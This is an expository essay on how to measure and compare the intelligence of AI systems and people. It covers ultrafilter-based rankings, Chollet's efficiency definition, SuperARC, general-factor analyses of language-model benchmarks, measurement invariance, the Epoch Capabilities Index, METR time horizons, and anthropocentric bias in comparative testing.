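One way to avoid the weights is to drop the numerical score and ask only which of two agents is more intelligent. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (Samuel Allen Alexander, 2019) does this with an imagined election in which each environment votes for the agent that earns more reward in it, or for a tie. A lead of 10,000 counts no more than a lead of 0.00001, since multiplying all of an environment's rewards by a constant leaves it essentially the same. The result therefore doesn't depend on the choice of units, which reversed the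 order of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on the exam and the Erdős problems.

Counting the environments' votes is harder. A theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow shows that, with finitely many voters and at least three options, every voting rule that meets certain mild conditions makes one voter a dictator. Here the dictator would be a single environment that settles every comparison. That would be a poor measure of intelligence, because for any agent there is another that takes the same actions in that environment and earns exactly as much while ignoring everything it observes.

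When environments are treated as voters, having infinitely many of them makes other voting rules possible. Alexander uses an ultrafilter, which amounts to a list of winning blocs. For any set of environments, either that set or its complement is a winning bloc. The overlap of two winning blocs is also a winning bloc, as is any set that contains one. In the ultrafilters that interest him, no single environment wins by itself. One agent is more intelligent than another if the environments in which it earns more reward form a winning bloc. Any two agents can then be ranked or tied, and the rankings are never circular.

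But every comparison depends on what Alexander calls an electorate, a sequence of environments together with a choice of winning blocs. An electorate of chess games against various opponents ranks agents by how well they play chess, and an electorate of other games may reverse the order. The choice of winning blocs can also reverse the order, even when the environments stay the same. Suppose agent p earns more reward in every even-numbered environment and agent q in every odd-numbered one. The rules require either the even-numbered or the odd-numbered environments to be a winning bloc but allow either choice, so either agent can rank higher.

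Alexander illustrates the choice by comparing an agent with a copy of itself that stops acting once it has earned a total reward of 1. If environments can also give negative rewards, the copy sometimes keeps what the original later loses, but sometimes misses large gains. Which is more intelligent depends on how much risk we want to take. He expects risk to be one of many such hidden parameters.

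The method is useful for proofs but not for testing, because mathematicians know that suitable ultrafilters exist but can't write one down. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) adopts the election because its mathematics is easier to handle than Legg and Hutter's infinite sum. Alexander doesn't think the definition really suits human beings, because a chess player, for example, gets better or worse from one game to the next, while the agents in his definition apply the same fixed rule in every environment.

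### Skill and the cost of acquiring it

All these measures rate an agent on what it achieves, regardless of how it gained the ability. Legg and Hutter accept that an absurdly large table of ready-made answers would be intelligent if it did well in enough environments. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, objected to this approach in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that developers can give a system nearly any level of skill at a given task by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. A chess program's skill may then owe more to its programmers' intelligence than to its own.

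Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. A system is more intelligent if it needs less prior knowledge and less experience to become good at tasks that differ from those it has already encountered. For a single task and a single course of training, the core of his formula divides the difficulty of generalising to the task by the sum of the system's priors and experience. If the difficulty is 0.6, a learner with priors of 0.2 that needs experience of 0.1 scores 0.6/(0.2 + 0.1) = 2. A learner with the same priors that needs experience of 0.4 scores 0.6/(0.2 + 0.4) = 1.

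Legg and Hutter had argued against including efficiency in the definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they wrote, we wouldn't call it more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. But their argument is about computing resources, while Chollet's is about information. The two sides are closer on information, since a slow learner also loses rewards under Legg and Hutter's formula. They disagree about the table of answers, which Chollet would count as a huge prior.

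His formula still has the earlier problems. It averages over tasks, weighting each by how much we value skill at it. It also measures difficulty, priors and experience by the lengths of shortest programs, so it needs a reference machine and nobody can compute it exactly.

According to Chollet, a fair comparison requires both systems to have the same scope of tasks. It should set a fixed threshold of skill and measure what each system needed to reach it. The systems should also start with comparable priors, because otherwise the one that already knows more will look like the faster learner.

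A person and a language model can both meet the first two conditions, at least for tasks presented as text or simple pictures. A tester might choose a new kind of puzzle and require nine correct solutions out of ten. The third condition is much harder, because the split between priors and experience depends on when we start counting. If we start before a model's training, it has few priors beyond its architecture, but its experience is equivalent to thousands of years of speech, by Griffiths's estimate for GPT-3. If we start when the finished model is given its first puzzle, its experience is a handful of examples, and everything it learned in training counts as a prior. For people, we can start at birth or on the morning of the test, and even a newborn has priors inherited through evolution.

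It wouldn't matter much where we drew the line between priors and experience if we could measure both, because they are added together. But no one knows how much evolution and schooling help a person with a particular puzzle, or how much its training text helps a model. Small errors are enough to spoil the comparison. In the example above, if the first learner's priors were really 0.5 rather than 0.2, its result would fall from 2 to 1, and it would no longer be ahead.

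Chollet's practical answer was ARC, a set of puzzles that require only knowledge people acquire very early, such as that objects persist, how to count, and simple geometry. But test-takers can still differ greatly in their preparation. A developer can train a model on thousands of similar puzzles, which few human test-takers have practised. When preparation differs this much, scores can be used to compare skill, and perhaps the number of examples each side needed during the test, but they don't yet measure intelligence in Chollet's sense.

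### A test built on short programs

In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026), including Hector Zenil of King's College London, use the mathematics of program length to test language models. They start from the idea that understanding data means finding a short program that reproduces it and predicts how it continues. They present the test as independent of human knowledge and as a yardstick for artificial superintelligence.

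In the first task, three AI forecasting models had to predict the next digit of a sequence of ones and zeros. On sequences with a hidden rule, the best model, Lag-Llama, was right 70% of the time, while the other two barely reached 50%, no better than chance. On random sequences, which cannot be predicted, all three were close to chance. In other tasks, chatbots had to write formulas or programs that generate a given list of whole numbers. They did worse as the lists became more complex, and most of ChatGPT's correct programs merely printed the list.

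The main score comes from 100 short binary sequences. A model gets full credit for a formula that captures a sequence's structure, a tenth for one that just lists the positions of the 1s, and a hundredth for copying the sequence out. The test multiplies each kind of credit by a factor between 0 and 1 for how well the answers compress the sequences. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 came first among the language models, with 0.042 out of 1. Its answers were all correct, but they only listed positions. Claude 3.5 scored 0.033 and was one of only two models that found any formulas capturing structure, which it did for 6% of the sequences. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and more than a dozen others scored 0.

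Although the test takes its questions from mathematics, its ranking of models still depends on arbitrary weights, the penalty factors of a tenth and a hundredth that the researchers chose. If only correctness counts, GPT-4.5 ties with a Gemini model that copied out every sequence, since both were right every time. Adding the compression factor puts Gemini ahead, 0.76 to 0.42, and adding the penalties as well puts GPT-4.5 ahead, 0.042 to 0.008.

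The scores of zero are also puzzling, because copying the string counts as a correct answer and it is hard to believe that GPT-5.2 can't copy a short binary string. Perhaps the newer models tried to find a real formula and failed, or misunderstood the deliberately minimal prompt. In either case, a score of zero is poor evidence about their capacity. None of the models tested is as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1.

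AIXI and the researchers' own method share the top score in the table, a perfect 1.000. AIXI's score can't be a measurement, because nobody can run AIXI, and the paper describes the method's score as one it would achieve by design. The method looks up short strings in a large precomputed table of tiny programs' outputs and cuts longer strings into blocks. It also supplies the complexity estimates that determine the other systems' scores, so the comparison uses one of the top scorers as its standard. King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence* quotes an emeritus professor at Goldsmiths who thinks the method deserves further study, which is reasonable but doesn't independently confirm the results.

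Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues admit that a different block size could change which sequences count as more complex, and that the method can miss patterns that run across blocks. They answer that the language models fail so broadly that fine distinctions don't matter. They left whole-number sequences out of the main ranking because models scored much higher on them, presumably by recognising sequences from their training. They also grant that a system could excel at the test and still lack common sense. They mean the test for any system but report no human scores, so it can't yet be used to compare any of these models with a person. They don't necessarily expect people to do well on it.

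Newer models often scored lower than their predecessors, even though they had improved on tests written for people, and the researchers infer that the two kinds of test measure different abilities. If the decline is real, it makes a single scale harder to justify. Scott Alexander's evidence that abilities rise together was strongest within one line of development, such as successive GPT models, but here two abilities would have moved in opposite directions within such a line.

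## Whether one number can sum up a system's abilities

SuperARC is an exception, since language models' scores on most tests have risen together. Psychologists have studied the same pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. He suggested that a single variable, which he called g for general intelligence, accounts for this. The more closely abilities are correlated, the better we can predict each one from a single overall score.

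### The general factor in people

A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of scores go together. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation between different mental tests in people at about 0.45 to 0.50. Suppose a large group takes three tests, and the scores correlate like this:

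| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Mental rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Mental rotation | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

Researchers use factor analysis to look for an unobserved variable that would produce such a table. They assume that each score depends partly on that variable and partly on things specific to the test, such as practice or luck. A test's loading is its correlation with the common variable. If two tests share nothing else, their correlation equals the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for mental rotation reproduce the table, since 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42.

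The square of a test's loading is the share of the variance (the spread in people's scores) on that test explained by the common variable. Here the squares are 64%, 49% and 36%, or about 50% on average. In real sets of tests, the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance. With more tests, no loadings fit the table exactly, so the software looks for the closest fit.

All these numbers describe differences between people. If everyone gained 20 points on every test, the correlations would stay the same, although everyone would be more able. If everyone were alike, there would be no differences to correlate and so no general factor, although each person could still do the tests. A thousand copies of one language model come close to this case. A person's score on the general factor therefore gives their standing among the people tested, unlike blood volume, which a doctor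 can measure in one patient without knowing anything about others.

The factor also doesn't have to correspond to a single cause. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes the statistical pattern from the theory that one capacity produces it. Supporters of that theory have suggested that the capacity is mental energy, processing speed or a particular network of brain regions. But in 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed that the pattern could come from overlap between tests. If a mind has 100 independent elements and each test draws on 50 of them at random, any two tests share about 25 elements, and their correlation is about 25/50, or 0.5. This is close to the average correlation between tests in humans, even though no element affects every test.

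### The same analysis for language models

To look for a general factor in machines, researchers treat each language model as a test-taker. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was an early example, with tasks ranging from summarising news articles to solving mathematical problems. Ilić and Gignac used models that developers had shared on the website Hugging Face, after removing near-duplicates. Kearns's Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), analysed a much larger collection from the same site and a set of puzzles on topics like logic, sarcasm and dates. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) took its scores from Artificial Analysis. Krakauer compiled published scores for major models released between 2019 and 2025, but few of the models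 had scores for every test, so his main analysis covers only part of the collection.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance that the largest factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues, 2023 | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

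The percentages are only roughly comparable. Kearns's 72%, for instance, is a share of the variance the tests have in common, not of the total variance. The highest figure also comes from the fewest models and the fewest tests.

Burnell and colleagues concluded that language models have more than one underlying ability. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and next-word prediction, and which together accounted for 82% of the variance. The factors correlated with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51. The study covered only 29 models, and the three-factor account fitted the data rather poorly. But instruction tuning, which is extra training in following requests, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) and worse next-word prediction (−0.50). This supports separating the factors, since a single overall score would hide the trade-off.

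Ilić and Gignac expected four narrower abilities, taken from a leading theory of human intelligence, with a general factor above them. A model with that structure gave no usable result, but one with a general factor and a single narrower factor for knowledge and reading fitted the data acceptably.

Their general factor was stronger than the human one, with an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. They suggest this is partly because models don't get tired or distracted, and partly because many tests had hundreds or thousands of questions, which reduces the effect of chance. When they kept only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Their tests also relied entirely on text, and verbal tests correlate at 0.55 to 0.60 in people too. So a good part of the difference from people may come from the choice of tests. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive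 Abilities* likewise treats its strong factor both as evidence of a general capability and as a sign that many popular tests measure the same thing.

### Why models improve on many tests at once

Size is the obvious possible explanation for the dominant factor, because models with more weights do better on nearly everything. Kearns argues that the factor is a proxy for the number of weights, and that treating it as a general ability means mistaking a design choice for a capacity.

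Kearns's own figures only partly support this. When he subtracted the effect of size from each score, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so most of it remained. The dominant factor does disappear in the analysis he prefers, which includes size, measured by the number of weights, and assumes that scores rise along an S-shaped curve, rather than a straight line, as ability grows. The three largest factors then account for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But he also reports that the S-shaped curve without size splits the variance almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%. The change of curve, rather than the addition of size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. That is a problem for his argument, and for anyone who treats the strength of such a factor as a fixed fact about language models.

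General ability among models could be real even if it correlated perfectly with their size, because size could be its cause. Older children outscore younger ones on most tests, largely because of their age, and people still consider the older children more able.

Release date is another common influence, since later models generally do better across the tests than early ones. Krakauer removed the steady upward trend from each test to compare each model's score with the score expected for its release date. The largest factor's share fell from 90% to 77%. This adjustment presumably also removes some of the effect of size, training data and better methods, which all changed over the same years.

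Shared training data is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out for why models that score well in one subject tend to score well in others. Developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text. If those collections include law, medicine and history, a model that absorbs more of the text will improve in all three subjects, even if they require no common skill. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the scores for law and ethics, health, and miscellaneous knowledge correlated at 0.98 or more, which seems to reflect breadth of knowledge more than problem-solving. They had no information about training data for most models, and they leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence or what they call achievement. A direct test would be to train models of the same size on different mixtures of text and check whether their scores still correlated across subjects missing from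 the mixture.

The pattern may also be weakening. Krakauer found that the largest factor accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% in the following months, and 64% from September 2024, when developers began releasing models trained to reason at length before answering. He thinks the new models introduced a second dimension of ability. But the last figure is based on four models, and he admits he can't confirm the change statistically.

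Krakauer also removes the general factor from the scores and finds that most of the remaining correlations are negative, which he interprets as specialisation that the general factor had concealed. Much of this negative correlation is a result of arithmetic. When five tests have almost equal loadings, removing their common component leaves five remainders that add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above zero on one test has to be below zero on at least one other. This alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25 between the remainders, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. Individual pairs could still be informative, such as school arithmetic and graduate-level science, which had a correlation of −0.80.

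The evidence suggests that language models have something like a general factor, at least up to 2025 and on text-based tests, though nobody has established its cause. This evidence supports using an overall score to compare one language model with another, but the score doesn't place a model on the human scale. The human factor comes from differences among people and the machine factor from differences among models, so the two could be equally strong and have nothing else in common.

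### What an IQ score means for a machine

An obvious way to try to bridge this gap is to give a model the same IQ test as a person. Test designers scale the scores so that a large human sample has an average of 100 and a standard deviation, a measure of how far scores typically lie from the average, of 15 points. A person with an IQ of 120 has scored higher than about 91% of that population, and so has a model that gives the same answers. Concluding that the model is more intelligent than 91% of people also relies on the connection, in people, between performance on these questions and many other abilities.

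Sanghi and Dowe demonstrated the problem in 2003 with a program of about 960 lines and a list of some 25,000 words. The program recognised a few common types of IQ question, such as continuing a series of numbers. It scored above the human average on some tests but could do nothing else.

The program's score lacks measurement invariance, the condition that a test measures the same thing in the same way in two groups, so that equal scores mean equal ability. Psychologists check for it when they use a test designed for one human group on another. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that it isn't clear in advance whether a test's validity carries over from people to language models.

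In the simplest version, a person's expected score on a test is a starting value plus a loading multiplied by ability. Suppose that on a vocabulary test the expected score is 10 + 2 × verbal ability for people, but 30 + 2 × verbal ability for language models, because most of the words appeared in their training data. A score of 40 corresponds to an ability of 15 in a person and 5 in a model. *Position* (2025), a paper against evaluating AI with human tests, explains that the strong form of measurement invariance requires both the starting values and the loadings to match. Here only the loadings match, a weaker condition called metric invariance. A 10-point gap still means a gap of 5 in ability among people and among models, so differences within each group are comparable, but a person's score can't be compared directly with a model's.

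In 2023, Dorner and colleagues tested for measurement invariance by giving three language models the BFI-2, a standard personality questionnaire. It measures five broad traits, such as extraversion, by asking people how strongly they agree or disagree with a set of statements. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) summarises the result as three failures.

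1. The models tended to agree with statements whatever they said, including pairs that point in opposite directions, like being talkative and being quiet. This shifted answers by up to 1.5 points.
2. In people, answers fall into five groups that match the five traits. The models' answers did not.
3. The statistical model that describes human answers fitted the machines' answers badly, even where the answers looked consistent by the usual check on a questionnaire's reliability.

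A larger study suggests that this was not a quirk of the three models chosen. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, gave 56 models and large human samples the same questionnaires and tasks on personality and attitudes to risk. A tendency to favour one end of the scale or a particular labelled option, regardless of content, accounted for 81 to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9 to 16% between people. A questionnaire that mostly measures extraversion in people may therefore, when given to models, mostly measure a tendency to agree.

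These results concern personality and don't transfer directly to ability tests, where questions have right answers and a habit of agreeing matters less. But ability tests can fail in a similar way if the questions that are hard for people aren't the ones that are hard for models. For example, GPT-4 counted 30 letters far more reliably than 29. Replacing lists of 30 letters with lists of 29 would hardly change people's scores but would make the model look very poor instead of excellent.

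A test can also be too easy to distinguish between models. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that eight language models all got full marks on a 50-question test of acquired knowledge, so the test could not rank them. The paper presents this result as evidence that human frameworks and language models are incompatible. It also adds a "theorem" that any general factor in models has nothing in common with the human one, but the scores don't establish either claim.

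### The Epoch Capabilities Index

People who follow AI progress more often cite single numbers designed for machines. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI). GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on this index by 166 to 164. Epoch AI doesn't simply average the benchmark scores, because most models have been tested on only some of the benchmarks and a score of 60% shows much more ability on a hard test than on an easy one.

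Instead, it estimates a capability C for each model, and a difficulty D and a slope a for each benchmark. The predicted score is

1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Software adjusts all these values until the predictions match the known scores as closely as possible. Two models that have never taken the same test can then be compared, provided that other models' results link the tests.

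On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and an illustrative slope of 0.1, the formula predicts 83% for Astra and 80% for Fable 5.1, so the two-point lead makes little difference. Epoch AI set the scale's units by convention, giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, a value of 130 and GPT-5 a value of 150. As with temperatures in Celsius, differences are meaningful but ratios aren't, so the values don't imply that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than the older model.

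The index orders language models among themselves, and the strong general factor is a good reason to think that this works reasonably well. It includes no people. Adding them by giving them the same benchmarks would require measurement invariance, because the formula assumes that each benchmark has one difficulty for everybody. A mathematician who scored 50% on the benchmark with a difficulty of 150 would be placed at 150, level with GPT-5. If she then scored 30% on a broad test of academic facts that is easy for language models, with a difficulty of 120 and the same slope, that result would place her at about 112. For most models the two estimates would be closer together. Her position depends on which test counts for more, so the problem of weighting returns.

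### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, measures them by how long tasks take people. It times people with the relevant skills on tasks, mostly in programming and related technical work. It then runs a language model on the same tasks and fits a curve that shows how the model's success rate falls as the human time increases. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts that it will succeed in half of its attempts.

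Suppose a model has a horizon of two hours. If its success rate follows a typical S-shaped curve, it might succeed at 80% of tasks that take people half an hour and 20% of those that take them eight hours. Another model with the same horizon but a flatter curve might succeed at 67% and 33%, respectively. A user who needs reliable help with short tasks should prefer the first model, even though both have the same horizon.

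The time horizon has a clear advantage over a score out of 100, since "two hours of skilled work" means something outside the test. But it is easy to misread. The two hours are how long the work would take a skilled person, and the model may finish it in a few minutes. The figure also doesn't make the model equivalent to a person who can manage tasks of up to two hours, because people mostly don't have a limit of that kind. A programmer who can finish a two-hour task can often finish an eight-hour one in the same field by working longer, and if she gives up, the reason may be boredom or poor pay.

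METR orders tasks by how long they take people, then measures how far along that order a model gets. People set the scale but are not measured on it. The scale works for a set of tasks if the ones that take people longer are generally also harder for models. This has held well enough in software for the curves to be useful, but it can't hold for every kind of work. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by hand would take a person weeks, but an ordinary computer does it instantly. On a test of such problems, a short arithmetic program would have a time horizon of years.

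## Fair tests for different kinds of subject

When a person and a language model take the same test, the conditions may suit one better than the other. The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky, who in 1965 distinguished competence, which is what speakers know of their language, from performance, which is what they do with it on a given occasion. Native speakers of English sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday" although they know the right form, and they fail to follow sentences with several clauses nested inside one another. Limited memory and attention are enough to explain these failures, and nobody concludes that the speakers don't know English grammar. Someone who has never learned Mandarin also fails to follow a Mandarin sentence, but does so because they lack the knowledge itself.

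"Knowledge" is an awkward word to apply to a machine, so *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) refers to a computational capacity instead, which leaves open whether a machine can know anything.

A test can miss a capacity that the subject has. When psychologists staged puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in the air, babies looked longer at the floating ones, as if surprised. This suggests they know that unsupported objects fall. A test based on how babies handle toys could miss this knowledge, since they drop them without seeming to care what gravity will do, perhaps only because they have poor control of their hands.

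A test can also seem to reveal a capacity that isn't there. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, give the example of Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic in the early 1900s. His owner was unknowingly giving him subtle cues to the right answers.

### Three ways to make a test fairer

Firestone thinks researchers should allow for a machine's limitations before drawing conclusions from its failures, as psychologists do with infants and chimpanzees. Brain-Score, a popular scheme, rates artificial networks by how closely their responses match those of human brains and human subjects. Firestone points out that a small child would almost certainly get a low score for behaviour, despite having a human brain. He suggests three remedies.

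The tester can impose human limits on the machine. Programs that beat people at video games often have access to the whole map at once and react faster than any person could. Human experts have found some of the programs' moves almost nonsensical, but the programs might play more like people if they lacked those advantages.

The tester can also impose the machine's limits on people. An image-recognition network typically has to choose from a fixed list of labels, and it processes each picture in a single pass. The tester can restrict people to the same list or show them each picture for only a moment.

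Sometimes it is better to give each subject a different task. Psychologists who study how rewards affect learning may reward adults with money, children with stickers and rats with water, because a rat has no use for money. The same reasoning changed the interpretation of an experiment on vision. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph that shows the cockpit and a wheel, but their accuracy drops sharply if the patch gets any smaller. On the same patches, the accuracy of artificial networks declined gradually, and researchers concluded that people recognise objects by discrete features and networks don't. However, those patches had been selected using experiments on people. When another team selected patches using experiments on the networks, the networks' accuracy dropped just as sharply. People and networks still rely on different features, but the difference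 is smaller than first claimed.

Testers have a lot of freedom in how they adapt a task, and someone who keeps changing a test until the machine passes hasn't learned much. But adapted tests can also confirm a difference. Researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught him American Sign Language, since a chimpanzee's vocal tract might prevent it from speaking. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

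Firestone found a similar case among machines. In 2018 researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two simple shapes were the same or different, a task similar to one that even ducklings can do. All nine stayed at or near chance. On one version of the problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was no better than chance after a million. Human limits can't explain this, because people did better, and neither can a restricted list of labels, because people and networks had the same two answers to choose from.

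The conclusion should concern only the networks tested and their training. The researchers suspected that networks that pass information only forwards were fundamentally incapable of this kind of visual reasoning. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, later found that feedback might not be necessary for it. According to Firestone, their solution relied on inefficient brute force. So the remaining difference is in how many examples humans and networks need, not in whether a forward-only network can learn the task.

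### The dispute over nested sentences

A sentence that begins "The keys that the man near the cabinets" should continue with a singular verb such as "holds", to agree with "man", and then a plural verb such as "are", to agree with "keys". One pair of subject and verb sits inside another, and many linguists regard the ability to handle such nesting as central to human language.

In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021), Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues tested four versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. They gave each version the beginning of a sentence and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the right verb form ("holds") or the wrong one ("hold"). Guessing would score 50%.

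On short sentences, such as "The keys that the man holds are red", the models made almost no errors on the inner verb ("holds"). The largest model also got the outer verb ("are") right nearly every time, while the smaller ones got it wrong up to 20% of the time when one noun was singular and the other plural. But when "near the cabinets" followed "the man", so that the singular noun stood between two plural ones, every model chose the wrong inner verb more than half the time. Random confusion would have produced errors about 50% of the time, so the models were biased towards the plural, presumably by the plural nouns on either side.

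In an earlier experiment, reported in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), the same group tested people on similar sentences in Italian. The participants too found the inner verb harder than the outer one, but they did better than chance. Lakretz and colleagues inferred that transformers are weak at recursive processing, which means applying one rule repeatedly to its own output.

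In 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Lampinen objected that people and models had faced different tests. The people had received instructions, examples and feedback, whereas the models had received only the sentences. Millière and Rathkopf report that when he reran the task with a few examples in the prompt, the language models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. According to *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024), Lampinen also found that people seemed to be near chance the first few times they met the hardest structures, even after their training.

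Examples might teach a trick instead of bringing out a capacity. In all the original test sentences, the inner verb agrees with the second noun, so a model could pass by following that rule without tracking the structure. But feedback could have taught people the same rule, so this objection doesn't show that humans have an advantage. The models also did well on more deeply nested sentences, where the rule fails. A good further check would be a sentence like "The keys near the doors that the man holds are red", in which the inner verb, "holds", doesn't agree with the second noun, "doors".

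Lampinen's rerun undermines the claim that people can handle such nesting and transformers in general can't. It doesn't prove that GPT-2 had the capacity, because the rerun tested a different model.

These results are old by the field's standards. By 2025, GPT-4 could identify who hit whom in sentences with up to four levels of nesting, which people generally can't interpret at all. Linguists excuse this human failure by pointing to limited memory, and consistency requires being willing to excuse machines too, but only for limitations they actually have. GPT-2 is a transformer with direct access to every word of an eight-word beginning, so forgetting the man can't explain why it chose "hold".

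The form of the answer can also affect the comparison. Wang, in *Evaluating the Linguistic Competence of Large Language Models*, asked native speakers how acceptable nested sentences were, and measured how improbable similar sentences were according to GPT-2 and a newer model, Gemma 2. Both models distinguished grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but less sharply than people did. Some of this difference may arise because people gave judgments while the models gave probabilities, which are always a matter of degree.

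### Bias against machines

Anthropocentric bias means missing or dismissing a capacity because it does not appear or work as it does in humans. Millière and Rathkopf describe two forms. "Auxiliary oversight" is the assumption that a failed test always shows that the capacity is missing. "Mechanistic chauvinism" is the assumption that a model which solves a problem differently from people lacks genuine competence, however well it performs. Better test conditions alone can't correct mechanistic chauvinism, because it concerns a system's inner workings, but they can correct auxiliary oversight. Millière and Rathkopf list three kinds of obstacle that testers overlook.

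A test can be unfair if the task requires an ability other than the one being tested. To test whether a model is sensitive to the difference between "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", we could ask it which sentence is better or compare the probabilities it assigns to the two. The psychologists Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that comparing probabilities often gives better results. Asking the model to choose also tests its ability to talk about grammar.

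Another obstacle is too little computation. We have seen that models benefit from writing out intermediate steps. A later revision of Millière and Rathkopf's paper adds a 2025 example, an experimental model called Huginn. It can run its internal processing repeatedly before answering, without writing anything down. Huginn had to complete a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in jars and needs larger jars because something is too big. With the same weights and the same question, it favoured "jars" after a few rounds, which makes no sense, but "glow sticks" after more rounds.

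The third is interference inside the model. Small transformers that learn addition on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2, may first memorise the answers in their training data. Even after the model has learned a general method for adding, the memorised answers can interfere with it, and performance on new problems stays poor until further training removes them.

With so many possible excuses, a determined defender could explain away any failure. Millière and Rathkopf therefore require that an auxiliary factor make performance worse and be conceptually separate from the capacity the test is meant to measure. The grammar example meets both requirements. In other cases, the excuse remains a hypothesis until somebody removes the obstacle and checks whether the model then succeeds, as Lampinen did.

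The philosopher Cameron Buckner thinks critics also misjudge the human side of the comparison. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner, 2021) calls the bias "anthropofabulation", which means scoring other minds against an inflated picture of human competence. The bias has a history in animal research, and an earlier draft, *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*, mentions experiments that tested children on a familiar caregiver's lap and chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas. Researchers who assume that human reasoning needs no such support won't notice that only the children received it.

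Buckner makes a similar argument about learning. He thinks the one encounter an infant seems to need with a new toy should count as tens of thousands of examples. If human vision takes in 10 to 12 images a second, ten minutes with the toy gives the infant 6,000 to 7,200 views, from many angles, and the brain replays some of them during sleep. For comparison, a standard collection for training image-recognition networks contains 14 million labelled pictures.

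The correction is reasonable, although thousands of views of one toy contain less information than pictures of thousands of different things. Other gaps are harder to close. AlphaGo, the program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol, played over 100 million games against itself, while Lee can't have played more than 50,000 in his life. To match that number, he would have to replay each of his games 2,000 times in his head, and he would still have learned from far fewer different games. Buckner argues that some popular objections to comparing such networks with human minds would count against people too. He doesn't claim to have shown that the two are alike.

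### Bias in favour of machines

Anthropomorphism is the opposite mistake, ascribing human-like capacities to a system without sufficient evidence. Animal psychologists have guarded against it since the nineteenth century with Morgan's Canon, the rule that one shouldn't explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one, such as instinct or simple association, explains it equally well. For a language model, the first lower explanation to rule out is usually that its training text contained the answers or very similar ones.

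Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues for stricter controls of this kind. In the Quanta Magazine interview *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI an "alien intelligence" that works by non-human mechanisms, and says researchers lack adequate methods for measuring it. She also counts babies and animals as alien intelligences, and wants to adapt the methods psychologists developed for studying them. The counting horse also appears in the interview as a warning.

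Mitchell's work on analogies is an example of a stricter control. In one kind of puzzle, ABC changes to ABE, and the task is to change MNO in the same way. The last letter moves two places along the alphabet, so the answer is MNQ. In 2023 Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on such puzzles. Mitchell and Martha Lewis then repeated the test with the letters of the alphabet in a different order. Suppose the new order begins X, K, B, P, D, M, T, A, R, W. If XKB changes to XKD, MTA should change to MTW. The principle is the same, but a model can no longer rely on the familiar alphabet. The models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lack a general capacity for analogy.

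According to Millière and Rathkopf, Webb's group replied that solving the altered puzzles requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which the models of the time did badly unless they could run a small program. People also have to count, but they can look back at the list. On this view, the altered alphabet tests counting as well as analogy.

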